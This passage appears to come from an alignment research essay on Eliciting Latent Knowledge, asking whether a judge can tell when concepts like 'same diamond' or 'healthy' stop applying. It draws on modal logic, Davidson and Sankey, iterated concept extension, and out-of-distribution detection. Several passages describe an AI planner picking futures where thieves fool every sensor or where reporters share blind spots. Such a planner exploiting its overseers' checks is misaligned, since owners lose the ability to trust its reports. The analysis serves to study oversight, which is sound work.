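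The hard part is learning that *u* is the bit to read. In familiar cases nobody has exchanged any atoms and the vault is on the ground, so *u* = *w* = 0. That leaves two familiar states, which differ only in *v*. Eight possible judges ignore *v* and pass both familiar states, and six of the eight also pass some unclear state. One of the six reads *w* instead of *u*. It rejects a clear theft because the vault is in orbit, and it passes a future in which the machines have exchanged every atom.

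One of the two safe judges reads only *u*. The other rejects anything unfamiliar, so it passes only the two familiar states and has a coverage of one half.

Examining the bits more closely would not help. A second predictor could use its first bit for the orbit and its third for the exchange of atoms. In familiar cases, its bits and the owner's labels would be the same as before, but the correct judge for one predictor would be dangerous for the other because the bits stand for different things. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between identifying a representation, which means being able to locate it, manipulate it and measure its effects, and interpreting it. Researchers might identify all three bits and still not know which one can leave the question unsettled.

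To choose correctly, they need to know that *u* stands for an exchange of atoms and *w* for an orbit. They also need to know that an exchange of atoms can leave people unsure whether a stone is the same one, while an orbit cannot. Some researchers argue that this second piece of knowledge is about human values. They don't need to know what *v* stands for. The example therefore supports a weaker version of premise 4, in which a judge needs to translate only the variables that could make people unsure whether a concept applies. The example has one such variable, but a real predictor might have a great many. If nearly every variable could make people unsure whether "healthy" applies, the judge would still have to translate almost all of them.

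### An exact judge of every question

Judging determinacy can be as hard as translating if the judge has to rule on every question people can construct. Suppose a judge is *exact*, meaning it passes all determinate questions and no others. Let *q* be a question that is determinate in the predicted future, and let *r* be a question known to be unsettled there. Then "*q* or *r*" is determinate exactly when the answer to *q* is "yes".

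A sentence is determinate if every admissible translation gives it the same answer. Each translation has to interpret all the words in a compound sentence at once, as Fine's completions do. Suppose the translations disagree about *r*. If *q* is true on every translation, so is "*q* or *r*", which is therefore determinate. If *q* is false on every translation, "*q* or *r*" has the same value as *r* on each one, so it is indeterminate.

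For example, suppose the SmartVault has a guard who is 1.8 metres tall, a borderline case of "tall". The owner asks the judge whether the sentence "This is the same diamond or the guard is tall" is clear. If the original diamond is still on the pedestal, the sentence is true wherever one draws the line for "tall", so the judge passes it. If a thief has left a substitute, the sentence is true only if the guard counts as tall, which is unsettled, so the judge rejects it. The owner can therefore learn of the theft from the judge's answer, even though the judge was only supposed to report whether questions were clear.

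An exact judge therefore gives its owner a full translator in three steps:

1. Submit "The guard is tall." If the judge passes it, try other borderline questions until the judge rejects one.
2. Submit the question that matters. If the judge rejects it, the question has no clear answer.
3. Otherwise, join the two questions with "or" and submit the result. If the judge passes it, the answer is "yes", and if not, the answer is "no".

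The owner doesn't need independent evidence that the guard's height is still a borderline case in the predicted future, because the judge provides it. Once the owner has a suitable borderline question, each further answer takes at most two more verdicts, so such a judge can't require much less computation than a translator that also reports when a question is unclear. If people could trust the judge, they could trust the translator too, and would have solved ELK for determinate questions.

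### The same result in modal logic

Logicians knew this reduction in another form. In modal logic, □*φ* means that *φ* is necessary, or true in every world that is possible from the current one. Noncontingency logic, which Montgomery and Routley began to develop in the 1960s, starts instead with Δ*φ*, which means that *φ* has the same truth value in all of those worlds. ∇*φ* means that *φ* is contingent, or true in some of those worlds and false in others. If we replace possible worlds with admissible translations, Δ means "determinate", ∇ means "unsettled", and □ means "true on every admissible translation".

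Δ is easy to define in terms of □, since a proposition is noncontingent if either it or its negation is necessary. Defining □ in terms of Δ is harder. Montgomery and Routley proposed that a proposition is necessary if it is noncontingent and true. That works only in systems where everything necessary is true, and here it would require people to already have at least one admissible translation. Any admissible translation answers a determinate question correctly, but people don't have one they can trust.

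Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch, in *Almost Necessary*, found a way around this in 2014 that needs only a contingent proposition:

∇*ψ* → (□*φ* ↔ (Δ*φ* ∧ Δ(*ψ* → *φ*)))

If some proposition *ψ* is contingent, then *φ* is necessary exactly when both *φ* and "if *ψ* then *φ*" are noncontingent. Putting *q* for *φ* and "not *r*" for *ψ* yields the reduction, because "if not *r* then *q*" is equivalent to "*q* or *r*", and "not *r*" is unsettled whenever *r* is:

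∇*r* → (□*q* ↔ (Δ*q* ∧ Δ(*q* ∨ *r*)))

For the harder half of the proof, suppose that *r* is unsettled and that *q* and "*q* or *r*" are both determinate. On some translation *r* is true, so "*q* or *r*" is true there. Since "*q* or *r*" is determinate, it must be true on every translation, including one on which *r* is false. On that translation *q* must be true, and since *q* is determinate, it is true on all of them.

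Fan and colleagues call the schema *almost-definability* because it depends on there being a contingent proposition, and logic alone doesn't guarantee one. (Pizzi had earlier added a special symbol to the language and assumed that it was contingent.) They show what happens without one by giving two models. In the first, only a world where *p* is true is possible, and in the second, only a world where *p* is false. No formula about contingency distinguishes the models, although *p* is necessary only in the first. In the SmartVault, if every question were determinate, an exact judge would pass everything and the vault's owner would learn nothing about the diamond. Adding a single borderline guard would give the owner access to every determinate answer. In practice, a guard or something else will nearly always be borderline.

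The logic also shows that to judge a compound question, a judge needs to know whether its clear parts are true, as well as which parts are clear. *Proof Theory for Non-Contingency Logic* (Sierra Miranda, Wang and Zenger, 2026) proves that *q* can be contingent even when "if *p* then *q*" and *p* are both noncontingent. In the paper's counterexample, *p* is false everywhere, so the conditional is true everywhere, whether or not *q* is true. For instance, if the diamond is plainly still there, "The diamond is gone" and "If the diamond is gone, the guard is tall" are both determinate, but "The guard is tall" remains unsettled.

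Sierra Miranda and colleagues mention another reading, on which □ means that a sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and Δ means that the axioms prove either the sentence or its negation. Someone who knows that a sentence is decidable in this sense can find the answer without using compounds, by listing proofs until one proves the sentence or its negation. This works because people can check a proof. They cannot find the right answer about a patient this way, because they cannot recognise it.

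### Questions a cheaper judge can accept

The reduction needs a judge that is exact and accepts compound questions. A judge for the SmartVault need not be either.

The judge could work from a fixed list of questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the owner is alive. In the three-bit example, a judge that accepts only "Is this the same diamond?" can keep reading *u* and never read *v*, because nobody can ask it about the guard. The scheme in which people delegate to a chain of successors also relies on only a few questions.

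However, the list has to exclude compound questions that look like simple ones, such as "Has the patient come to any harm?" If the patient has died, the answer is clearly "yes". If the patient is alive and the only doubt is whether having machines for organs counts as harm, the answer is unclear. In futures with such machines and no other injuries, an exact judge for this question would therefore reveal whether the patient was dead. One such question doesn't make the judge a complete translator, but it does require the judge to do some of the translator's work.

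Some compounds are harmless because a verdict on whether they are determinate reveals nothing about the answers to their clear parts. Negating a question never changes whether it is determinate. If *q* is clear and *r* is not, "*q* if and only if *r*" is unsettled whichever answer *q* has. The same goes for anything built solely from "not" and "if and only if", because changing the answer to a clear part can only reverse the whole sentence on every translation at once. With "and" or "or", the answer to one clear part can settle the whole, so a verdict can reveal that answer.

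Alternatively, the judge can be one-sided, sometimes rejecting clear questions but never passing unclear ones. A simple rule is to pass a compound question if the judge passes every part, and otherwise to reject it. This is safe if the judge never passes an unclear part, since a combination of clear parts is always clear. The rule rejects "This is the same diamond or the guard is tall" in every future, with or without a theft, so the owner learns nothing from the rejection. A more permissive one-sided test might pass that sentence in some futures, and each pass would then prove that the diamond is the original.

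The drawback of the simple rule is that it rejects every sentence that is clear only because of how its unclear parts fit together, such as "This is the same diamond or it is not" after the exchange of atoms. A planner that uses the rule will miss some good plans, but it can apply the rule without an answer to *q*.

Premise 4 therefore holds for a judge that must be exact on every question people could phrase, provided that at least one question is unsettled. It does not apply to a judge that handles only a short list of questions or is allowed to reject clear cases, and the plan to avoid unclear futures needs only a judge of this kind. Such a judge still has to find the variables that matter, which requires some translation.

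### Davidson on concepts nobody could translate

The idea that people cannot see where a concept fails until they can translate has a counterpart in philosophy. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody could judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

Davidson began with a language of which no significant part can be translated. He suggested that any evidence that some activity was untranslatable would also be evidence that it wasn't speech. He wanted to argue for this rather than stipulate it. Treating sounds as speech means crediting the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and nobody can work these out without interpreting the words. An alien set of concepts would also have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he thought we can't understand truth in another language apart from translation into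 our own.

Adding an intermediary does not help. Davidson imagined a Saturnian whose language we can translate, and who translates from Plutonian, which we cannot. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating, and then whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. Using a second AI to interpret the predictor raises the same questions.

If none of the predictor's variables could be translated, the circularity argument would succeed for much the same reason. Nobody could say that the question "Is the patient healthy?" no longer had an answer in some state, because nobody could say that the state included a patient. But Davidson allowed that people can be clear about failures of translation that are "local enough", since they can describe them against a background of successful translation. If two languages pick out the same objects, it makes sense to say that one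 has a word for a class of them and the other does not. The two stones are a local failure. People who can translate the variables for stones, atoms and pedestals can describe the exchange and see that "same diamond" might now mean either of two things, without having to decide between them.

*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey 1990) replies to Davidson on behalf of Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who had argued that some scientific theories cannot be translated into each other. Sankey argues that this failure occurs between the vocabularies of theories, which belong to a wider language that both sides can share. Kuhn limited the failure to a small group of terms in each theory, while Feyerabend thought it went further. "Dephlogisticated air", a term from eighteenth-century chemistry, has no translation into the theory of oxygen, yet people who used it were sometimes referring to oxygen.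 A historian can explain in ordinary English which uses of the term refer to something and which do not, and a determinacy judge needs to do something similar for "healthy".

Sankey also denied that understanding requires translation. Children learn a first language without translating, and bilingual people can understand a foreign word that has no equivalent in their other language. This is a fair objection to premise 4, since it means people could learn how the predictor's variables work without ever writing down a mapping. But it doesn't make the judge easier to obtain, because someone that fluent in the predictor's variables could read *v* as easily as *u* and would simply answer the question.

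Another of Sankey's examples is more promising for a judge with few resources. People can often recognise a code before they have broken it, from its form and from where and how they find it. So they can learn some facts about a message before they know its meaning. But the loss of a clear answer probably isn't one of those facts, because *u* and *w* look exactly alike, while random noise usually looks different from a cipher.

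A concept can break down even if nobody can recognise the breakdown, though Davidson's argument could lead people to conclude otherwise. Sankey objected that the lack of a test for untranslatable languages does not show that there are none. The objection matters more here than in a debate about languages, because a planner can choose a future in which "healthy" has lost its meaning whether or not anyone can notice.

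It is also unclear how much of Davidson's argument applies to a predictor, which may not be a speaker. His method starts from the sentences a speaker accepts as true and interprets them so that most are true. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI may have no beliefs or desires for such a method to start from. Even if it does, its categories may not match any human ones. Davidson's assurance that interpretation must largely succeed would then be of little use.

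Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to proceed without a full translation. In *bridging*, people look for a concept of their own that overlaps with the AI's, much as a verbal description captures part of a painting. This could be enough for a judge, because even a rough description of *u* as "something that changes what the stone is made of" would show that the variable might matter to whether the diamond is the same. In *integration*, people adopt the AI's concept, for example by defining a new word that applies to whatever the AI sorts into that category. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) similarly recommends coining words for machine concepts.

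A new word for *u* would let people talk about the variable and ask which futures have it, but they still wouldn't know whether a stone with that property is the same diamond. They might learn this from examples, as people learn many other words, but *u* is 0 in every example from the familiar cases.

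## Does knowing where a concept stops applying require knowing human values?

In the example of the two stones, a judge has to know that exchanging a diamond's atoms can leave people unsure whether it is the same diamond, while launching it into orbit cannot. This distinction comes from people rather than from physics, and it may depend on what they want from diamonds. If it does, recognising where a concept stops applying would require some knowledge of human values.

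ARC wanted to avoid teaching an AI human values, so it would be awkward if the AI had to know them to tell where a concept stops applying. In ARC's approach, the AI learns people's concepts and answers factual questions about each plan, and people weigh the answers by their own values. The training data therefore includes questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not questions like "Should we carry out this plan?"

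In 2022, several alignment researchers responded to ARC's request for feedback by arguing that such data cannot be enough. They argued that people revise their concepts when they meet something sufficiently new, and that their values determine how. An AI could therefore learn every concept people have now without knowing how they would extend those concepts. The researchers also argued that a safe method could not avoid the problem by extending concepts only a little, because small extensions can be repeated until they add up to a large one.

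### Two guarantees

Let *C* be a set of cases in which a question has a "yes" or "no" answer, and let *E* be the familiar cases within it. A method for extending the concept receives a predictor and correctly labelled cases from *E*, and returns a reporter. The proponents of the argument require two guarantees:

- *Safety:* the reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- *Generalisation:* the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

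The reporter may answer "no" when the truth is "yes", which at worst makes the planner reject a good plan. Safety and generalisation are each trivial to guarantee alone, because a reporter that memorises the labels and answers "no" to everything else is safe, and one that answers at random will generalise.

In one of the proponents' examples, a predictor translates Hungarian essays into English. People want to know whether an essay is about astrology, which can be hard to tell because the essay may never use the word. The familiar cases are essays with a child's vocabulary. A reporter might answer "yes" whenever a particular neuron becomes active during the translation. This reporter meets both guarantees if the neuron stays inactive for every essay on another subject and becomes active for at least one harder essay about astrology.

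Some predictors make this impossible. For example, a giant lookup table that pairs each essay with its translation would have no intermediate steps for a reporter to read. The method therefore only has to work on predictors that do *useful computation*, meaning that some simple function of their internal values satisfies both guarantees. The proponents don't define "simple". A looser standard makes it more plausible that people could find such predictors but less plausible that a method could find the right function, and a stricter standard does the reverse.

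### Repeating a safe extension

Given such a method, the argument runs as follows:

1. Start with the familiar cases in which people answer "yes". Call this set *B₀*.
2. Train a predictor and use the method to get a reporter. It answers "yes" in a set of cases *B₁*, at least one of which is unfamiliar.
3. Take the union of *B₀* and *B₁*. Neither contains a mistaken "yes", so the union doesn't either.
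4. Label the new cases "yes", and add them to the familiar cases and the training data.
5. Train another predictor, with different sensors or a different prediction task if necessary, and repeat.

This produces a growing collection of reporters, which together answer "yes" whenever any of them does. The process reaches a *fixed point* when another round adds nothing. Suppose people can always find a predictor that does useful computation as long as any true "yes" is still missing. Then the process cannot get stuck early, and at the fixed point the collection answers every case in *C* correctly. (The proponents assume that such a predictor exists until the familiar set includes all of *C*. That is slightly too strong, because a safe reporter never adds a case where the answer is "no".)

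The proponents don't recommend building this. They doubt any method could meet both guarantees, because they find it very implausible that a few easy labels could produce a perfect reporter.

But the assumption that people can always find a useful predictor may be the implausible part. The proponents expect that some prediction task could force a predictor to learn what it needs to add at least one more case. Yet a predictor does not need to represent a swap that no sensor will ever register, and more training on sensor data would not change that.

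The process can also go on forever without reaching the fixed point. A critic imagined that the familiar essays were all simple and under 100,000 characters. A new reporter could delete one space from the end of an essay and check whether the rest was familiar. The next could delete two spaces, and so on. Every round would safely add some essays, but even infinitely many rounds would never reach a long essay that ended in a full stop.

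The proponents accepted this and suggested requiring each round to resolve a fixed share of the remaining cases. If the share were 10%, 44 rounds would leave less than 1% unresolved. But this is a much stronger requirement than resolving a single new case each round, and a method that generalises only a little might not meet it.

### Small errors and shared blind spots

No realistic reporter is perfectly safe, and small risks add up over repeated rounds. If each round has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a false "yes", the chance of at least one false "yes" after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

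| Rounds | Chance of at least one false "yes" |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 rounds, each round can have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of error. Even this limit is optimistic, because a false "yes" becomes training data for later rounds and makes further errors more likely.

The process could take an enormous number of rounds. A vault with 20 on-off actuators has about a million possible settings. If half of them are safe and each round adds one, the process takes about half a million rounds. With an error rate of 1 in 1,024 per round, the chance of making no mistakes is less than 1 in 10²²². With 500 actuators, the process would need more rounds than the number of operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. The proponents replied that their argument only requires the process to be possible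 in principle. That answers the objection about time, but errors undermine the argument even in principle, because the union of two sets is safe only if both sets are.

One proposal is to reduce errors by training several reporters on different sensors, such as cameras, microphones and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), and accepting a "yes" only when all of them agree. This works if the reporters make independent mistakes. A critic constructed a case in which they all make the same mistake, and working through it with example numbers shows that requiring agreement can make things worse.

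Suppose the diamond is safe in 5,000 of 10,000 futures. Each reporter answers "yes" in its own random half of these, but all of them also answer "yes" in the same 100 futures where a thief has used a trick that fools every sensor. About 4% of the futures that a single reporter passes are thefts. If ten reporters have to agree, only about five safe futures remain, along with all 100 thefts, so about 95% of the futures that pass are thefts. A planner that searches for a "yes" would tend to find these shared errors.

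### What repetition cannot add

Other critics objected that repetition cannot create information. If a method can infer a new label from the original data, the data already implied that label, so adding it to the training set provides no new evidence. The proponents agreed that no procedure can do better than an optimal use of the evidence. But many rounds might be the steps of one long calculation that works out what the original labels imply, and the objection doesn't establish how much that is.

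Each round can use a new predictor and new sensors, which may add information about the world. That may be enough when the answer to a question exists but is hidden, but not when people have never settled what the question means in the situation being judged. The process adds no new labels from people, so anything it learns about what people mean must come from the original labels, the method's built-in assumptions, or human behaviour that the predictor has learned to forecast.

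That last possibility partly answers the proponents' question of where information about values could come from. A predictor that forecasts how people react to events may contain much information about what they value, even if every label concerns a diamond. But a reporter would still have to find that information and interpret it correctly.

One critic thought the puzzle arose from treating the method's guesses as if they were as good as the original labels. A method could instead become less confident the further it extended a concept. If its confidence fell by 1% with each step, it would drop below 95% at the sixth step, and a planner that required 95% confidence would stop there. This prevents endless extension, but the method still needs a rule for how much a given change should reduce its confidence. Rotating a diamond should reduce it very little, while replacing all the diamond's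 atoms should reduce it a lot.

### Which cases the guarantee covers

The proponents define *C* as a set of cases with objective answers, and they let people leave out cases like a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. But when they discuss what the fixed point would imply, they describe a reporter that has to extend concepts to situations where the question's meaning is in doubt. A critic argued that this shift explains the apparent paradox.

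A perfect reporter would be remarkable even if *C* contained only clear cases, but it would not need to know how people revise their concepts. If *C* also contains unclear cases, there is much less reason to believe that people can always find a useful predictor, so it is not surprising that assuming they can has strange consequences.

This seems right as an objection to the paradox, but it does not help with recognising unclear futures. The safety guarantee applies only within *C*, so someone still has to work out whether a predicted future is in *C*. In the example of the two stones, the translator that goes by history meets both guarantees, since it is never wrong in a clear case and correctly answers "yes" when the original diamond is in orbit. A future in which atoms have been exchanged is outside *C*, so a "yes" there does not violate the safety guarantee, but a planner could still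 choose that future.

One repair is to have the reporter answer "yes" only when the answer is *clearly* "yes", meaning that every admissible translation gives "yes". Such a reporter is also a one-sided determinacy judge, because each "yes" shows that the question has a clear answer. If people could repeat the process to its fixed point for a question and again for its negation, they would know exactly which cases are clear. The critic's objection no longer applies to this version, since *C* can now include every case. But it is much less obvious that labels from familiar cases contain enough information to locate the boundary.

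### The visiting pilot

The proponents conclude that any method for extending people's concepts needs knowledge of human values, whether or not it ever stops. If it never stops, it will eventually have to extend concepts to situations people have never considered, and to do this well it must know what purposes the concepts serve. If it does stop, it must recognise when people would want to revise a concept if they understood what was happening. They think this also requires knowledge of values, because people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals. They don't think a fixed outer limit would be enough, because the method might find a variable that looked like an excellent match for the concept and would need some reason not to rely on it.

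They illustrate this with a paragliding event where people distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. The distinction mattered for legal and practical reasons, but whether a pilot had a licence was a plain fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. People easily accommodated the visitor, but there were several reasonable ways to do so, and their choice depended on their goals.

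Choosing how to classify the visitor does depend on those goals, but noticing that there is a choice may require much less. A critic suggested that the familiar pilots had either both a licence and experience or neither. A system could notice that the visitor had only one of the two and decline to make a classification.

To do so, the system needs some idea of which features might matter. If the pilots with neither a licence nor experience all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, names would fit the labels as well as licences or experience do. A system that treated names as relevant would refuse to classify a licensed, experienced pilot called Sarah.

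Even so, a list of features that might matter contains much less information than a full account of people's values. Suppose that in familiar cases, ten features are either all present or all absent. These are only two of the 1,024 possible combinations. A judge that accepts only those two needs only the list. A rule for extending the concept might have to decide whether it applies in the other 1,022, and many of those decisions could depend on how people weigh one feature against another.

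The list can be too long without making the judge unsafe. If it includes ten irrelevant features, and each independently matches the familiar pattern in 90% of new clear cases, the judge still passes about 35% of those cases. Leaving out a relevant feature is more serious, because the judge may then pass an unclear case.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the underlying problem *model splintering*. It occurs when a concept that works in one model of the world breaks up in another, as "qualified pilot" might split into "licensed" and "experienced". In his work on *concept extrapolation*, an AI looks for different ways to extend a concept, all consistent with the existing labels. Where these extensions disagree, the AI can ask people or act cautiously. Then it only has to detect the disagreement, and people can resolve it using their own values.

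The critic also argued that some concepts may be natural enough for a system to learn without much help. An image generator trained on faces can produce faces it has never seen and hardly ever produces anything else, so it seems to meet both guarantees. But generating faces is easier than judging whether an arbitrary image shows one. Another participant pointed out that such a model can misjudge an image that looks nothing like a face simply because the image contains very little noise. A determinacy judge has the harder task because it must assess futures that a planner has selected from a great many.

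The proponents added that people may want to ask about something the generator never had to learn, such as whether the person in a photograph is lying. The generator's variables may contain useful clues, but a reporter could misread them even if the generator is good at producing faces.

### The mirrored dog and the mirrored diamond

In the proponents' other example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Many molecules in living things exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called *chirality*, and a body that can digest one form may be unable to digest the other. The mirrored dog would look healthy but would starve, because no food on Earth could sustain it. An owner who had never heard of chirality would not know why.

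Turning a dog into its mirror image is dangerous for the dog, but doing the same to a diamond is harmless, as is moving or rotating either one. The proponents ask how a system could know which of these simple geometric changes is dangerous. They think it would need to know what people value in a dog and in a diamond.

Yet much of the difference is factual, since dogs have to eat and diamonds don't. A predictor that can forecast the weeks after the operation has to forecast that the dog will starve. In the familiar cases, every healthy dog can digest ordinary food, so the operation breaks the usual connection between being healthy and being able to live on dog food. A judge could treat any such break as a warning without knowing that people love their dogs.

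The operation would also break other connections. The dog's heart would be on the other side of its chest, and any patch on its left ear would be on its right. A judge that rejected futures for any broken connection would reject them for these changes too. To reject a future over the food but not the patch, it has to know which connections matter to people when they call a dog healthy. The proponents are right that this involves something like knowledge of values. But a judge without that knowledge can reject futures with either change, which reduces its coverage without making it less safe, provided it can detect the broken connections.

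The proponents agreed that a system should ideally refuse to answer questions about mirror images, but they worried about how it would learn to do so without someone writing a special rule, since there would always be another example after mirror images. They also considered rejecting all very sophisticated plans, but feared that such a system could not compete with less careful ones. Excessive caution is a serious problem for a practical judge, because if almost every useful plan breaks some connection that held in familiar cases, a judge with no information about what matters will reject almost everything.

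The dog is also not a particularly good example of a concept that stops applying. Someone who understood the operation might say that the dog was healthy but had nothing it could eat, like a healthy dog stranded on a bare rock. They would say "no" if asked whether the dog would be alive in a year. The proponents acknowledge that an ordinary question about food would reveal the danger. The owner's problem is that they didn't think to ask it, and a judge that only checked whether "healthy" still had a clear meaning might not help them.

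### Staying within a safe closure

A critic proposed a stopping point for a method that might require no knowledge of values beyond what the familiar cases contain. One could start from those cases and add everything that follows from them under fairly weak assumptions. The resulting set, called the *closure*, would include many futures that people can't label but exclude those where it is unclear whether the concept applies. Repeating the method would then lead to the closure rather than a perfect reporter. On this view, the main concern in ELK is the many futures in which the diamond is unambiguously present or absent but people can't tell which, so a method could be very useful without going beyond the closure.

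The simplest such assumption is that whatever follows logically from a clearly true statement is also clearly true. For example, if the diamond is clearly in the left half of the vault, it is clearly in the vault. This assumption is safe however people might make "vault" more precise, because if a statement is true on every admissible translation, so is anything that follows from it.

But labels for last year's events don't logically imply anything about a strange future next year, so the closure also needs general rules. One might be that moving a diamond a little doesn't change which diamond it is. Applied enough times, this rule implies that a diamond moved into orbit is still the same diamond, which is correct.

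Another harmless-sounding rule might be that replacing a single atom doesn't change which diamond it is. But a one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and applying the rule that many times leads to a stone with none of its original atoms, which is one of the unclear cases that the closure should exclude. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else.

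The assumptions behind a closure therefore have to be safe however often the method applies them. People can sometimes check this by considering the end result. They can see that a diamond carried to the Moon is still the same diamond, and that a diamond with entirely new atoms may not be. They draw on their own understanding of diamonds, including whatever values lie behind it, but the method doesn't need a model of those values. It needs a list of rules that people have approved and a way to recognise, from the predictor's variables, that only those rules are at work in a future. That recognition still requires some translation.

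### What an impossibility result would rule out

The proponents looked for a formal proof that no method could meet both guarantees but did not find one. They also found no contradiction in the fixed point, and they say their claim that the dilemma has no reasonable solution is informal.

One attempt used David Wolpert's work on devices that observe a deterministic universe from within it. Wolpert proved that no such device can correctly infer the opposite of its own output. For example, a reporter cannot correctly answer the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" The proponents thought they could derive a similar limit for methods that extend concepts, but it would apply only to self-referential questions, not to questions such as whether a patient is healthy.

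Even a complete proof would rule out only a guaranteed, automatic extension of people's concepts from a limited set of familiar cases. It would not affect ordinary machine learning, which tolerates some mistakes. People could still study a predictor piece by piece until they understood it themselves, and then decide how to extend their concepts.

The proponents also imagine a person whose mind runs on a computer and who has time to study a predictor based on an entirely new physics. This person could work out what "diamond" should mean in the new theory and tell everyone whether there is still a diamond in the vault. They would have to choose the most reasonable way to extend the concept, and that choice would depend on their own values. Others could rely on the answer to the extent that they shared those values.

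## What familiar, labelled cases can certify

In the same 2022 discussion, a critic of the argument from repeated extension replied that nobody has to decide what "diamond" should mean under a new physics if the planner can avoid the futures where that question comes up. A question need not have a true answer in every case. If someone takes the diamond apart into molecules and puts it back together, the reporter can answer "ambiguous" and the planner can look for another plan. The planner needs only one future in which the diamond is clearly safe, so people can leave the stranger arrangements of molecules unlabelled.

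This weakens the circularity argument, because a one-sided test only has to stay well short of the point where a concept stops applying, without locating that point. A judge that passed only plans in which the diamond stays in a locked case would reject almost every clear future, but it would be good enough if one of the plans it passed kept the thief out. However, the critic conceded that people might be unable to test for ambiguity themselves, and relied on a solution to ELK to do it. Without one, people have only the familiar cases, their labels for them, and the predictor's internal state in each.

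The test also has to work on the plans that the planner's search favours. Suppose a planner considers 10 million plans, 1% of which lead to unclear futures. A test wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 of the unclear futures and correctly passes 1 in 10 of the clear ones, so 100 unclear plans and 990,000 clear ones get through. A random pick from these would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an unclear future. But the planner picks the plan with the best-looking video. If the unclear futures contain patients with machines for organs, and these patients look fitter than everyone else, the 100 unclear plans will rank highest and the planner will pick one of them.

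Trials cannot easily rule out errors this rare. To be 95% confident that a test passes fewer than one in a million unclear futures, people would have to see it reject about 3 million of them in a row. Those futures would also have to resemble the ones the planner will find.

### Distance from the familiar cases

One cautious approach is to accept only futures that resemble the familiar ones. Checking for this resemblance is a form of *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A common method estimates the probability density of the training data and flags any input where the density is low.

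However, density depends on the coordinates. Suppose a predictor stores the diamond's distance from the vault door as a number *x* between 0 and 1, and every distance is equally likely in familiar cases. The density of *x* is then 1 everywhere, so no position is more typical than any other. Another predictor stores *y* = *x*² instead. The chance that *x*² is at most *y* is the chance that *x* is at most √*y*, which is √*y*. Differentiating gives a density of 1/(2√*y*), so positions near the door look far more typical than positions at the back. A third predictor that stores *z* = 1 − (1 − *x*)² reverses the ranking.

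| Position of the diamond | Density in *x* | Density in *y* | Density in *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the door (*x* = 0.1) | 1 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Near the back (*x* = 0.9) | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |

All three predictors hold the same information, and the diamond is in the same place whichever number they store.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this problem is very general. Under weak conditions, a continuous and invertible change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. More data would not help, since these results assume a perfect density model. In one of their examples, an image is almost entirely near-black, with a few white pixels. People would call the white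 pixels outliers, but the density methods flag only a particular dark shade of grey.

A ratio between the densities of familiar cases and anomalies avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But as Le Lan and Dinh note, someone then has to guess how the anomalies are distributed. To build a determinacy judge this way, people would need a fair idea of what unclear futures look like in the predictor's variables, which is most of the knowledge they lack.

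Learning theory gives similar reasons for caution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that, when familiar and outlying cases never overlap, a learner can succeed only if its candidate rules include every possible way of dividing the cases, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Such a learner can succeed by accepting exactly the cases it has seen, which is safe but useless for choosing new plans.

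Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic. They show that several of them become positive if the number of examples a learner needs may vary from problem to problem, rather than one number having to be enough for every problem. This is encouraging for ordinary applications but less helpful here, because people who don't know which kinds of unclear future the planner might find can't tell when they have collected enough examples.

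### Being new and being unclear

Most detectors in practice reuse a classifier trained on familiar inputs. Some measure how far a new input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and others measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can't expect either measure to show whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

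Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used the distance between features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they set the uncertainty-based detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

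Most features are irrelevant to any particular difference, which is part of the problem. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space improved one distance-based method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But Li and colleagues had to look at the outside images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one set of images made others harder to detect. The SmartVault's owner has the same difficulty in the three-bit example, where nothing in the familiar cases shows which bit to read.

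Bigger models reduce these errors slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and outside images, which no real detector could do. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier ranked a familiar image as more unusual than an outside one over 5% of the time on a difficult set.

Training the network on examples of objects outside its classes helps only if the outside objects it encounters later resemble those examples. In one experiment, the network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another method trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outside images. This improved detection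 on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed harmlessly.

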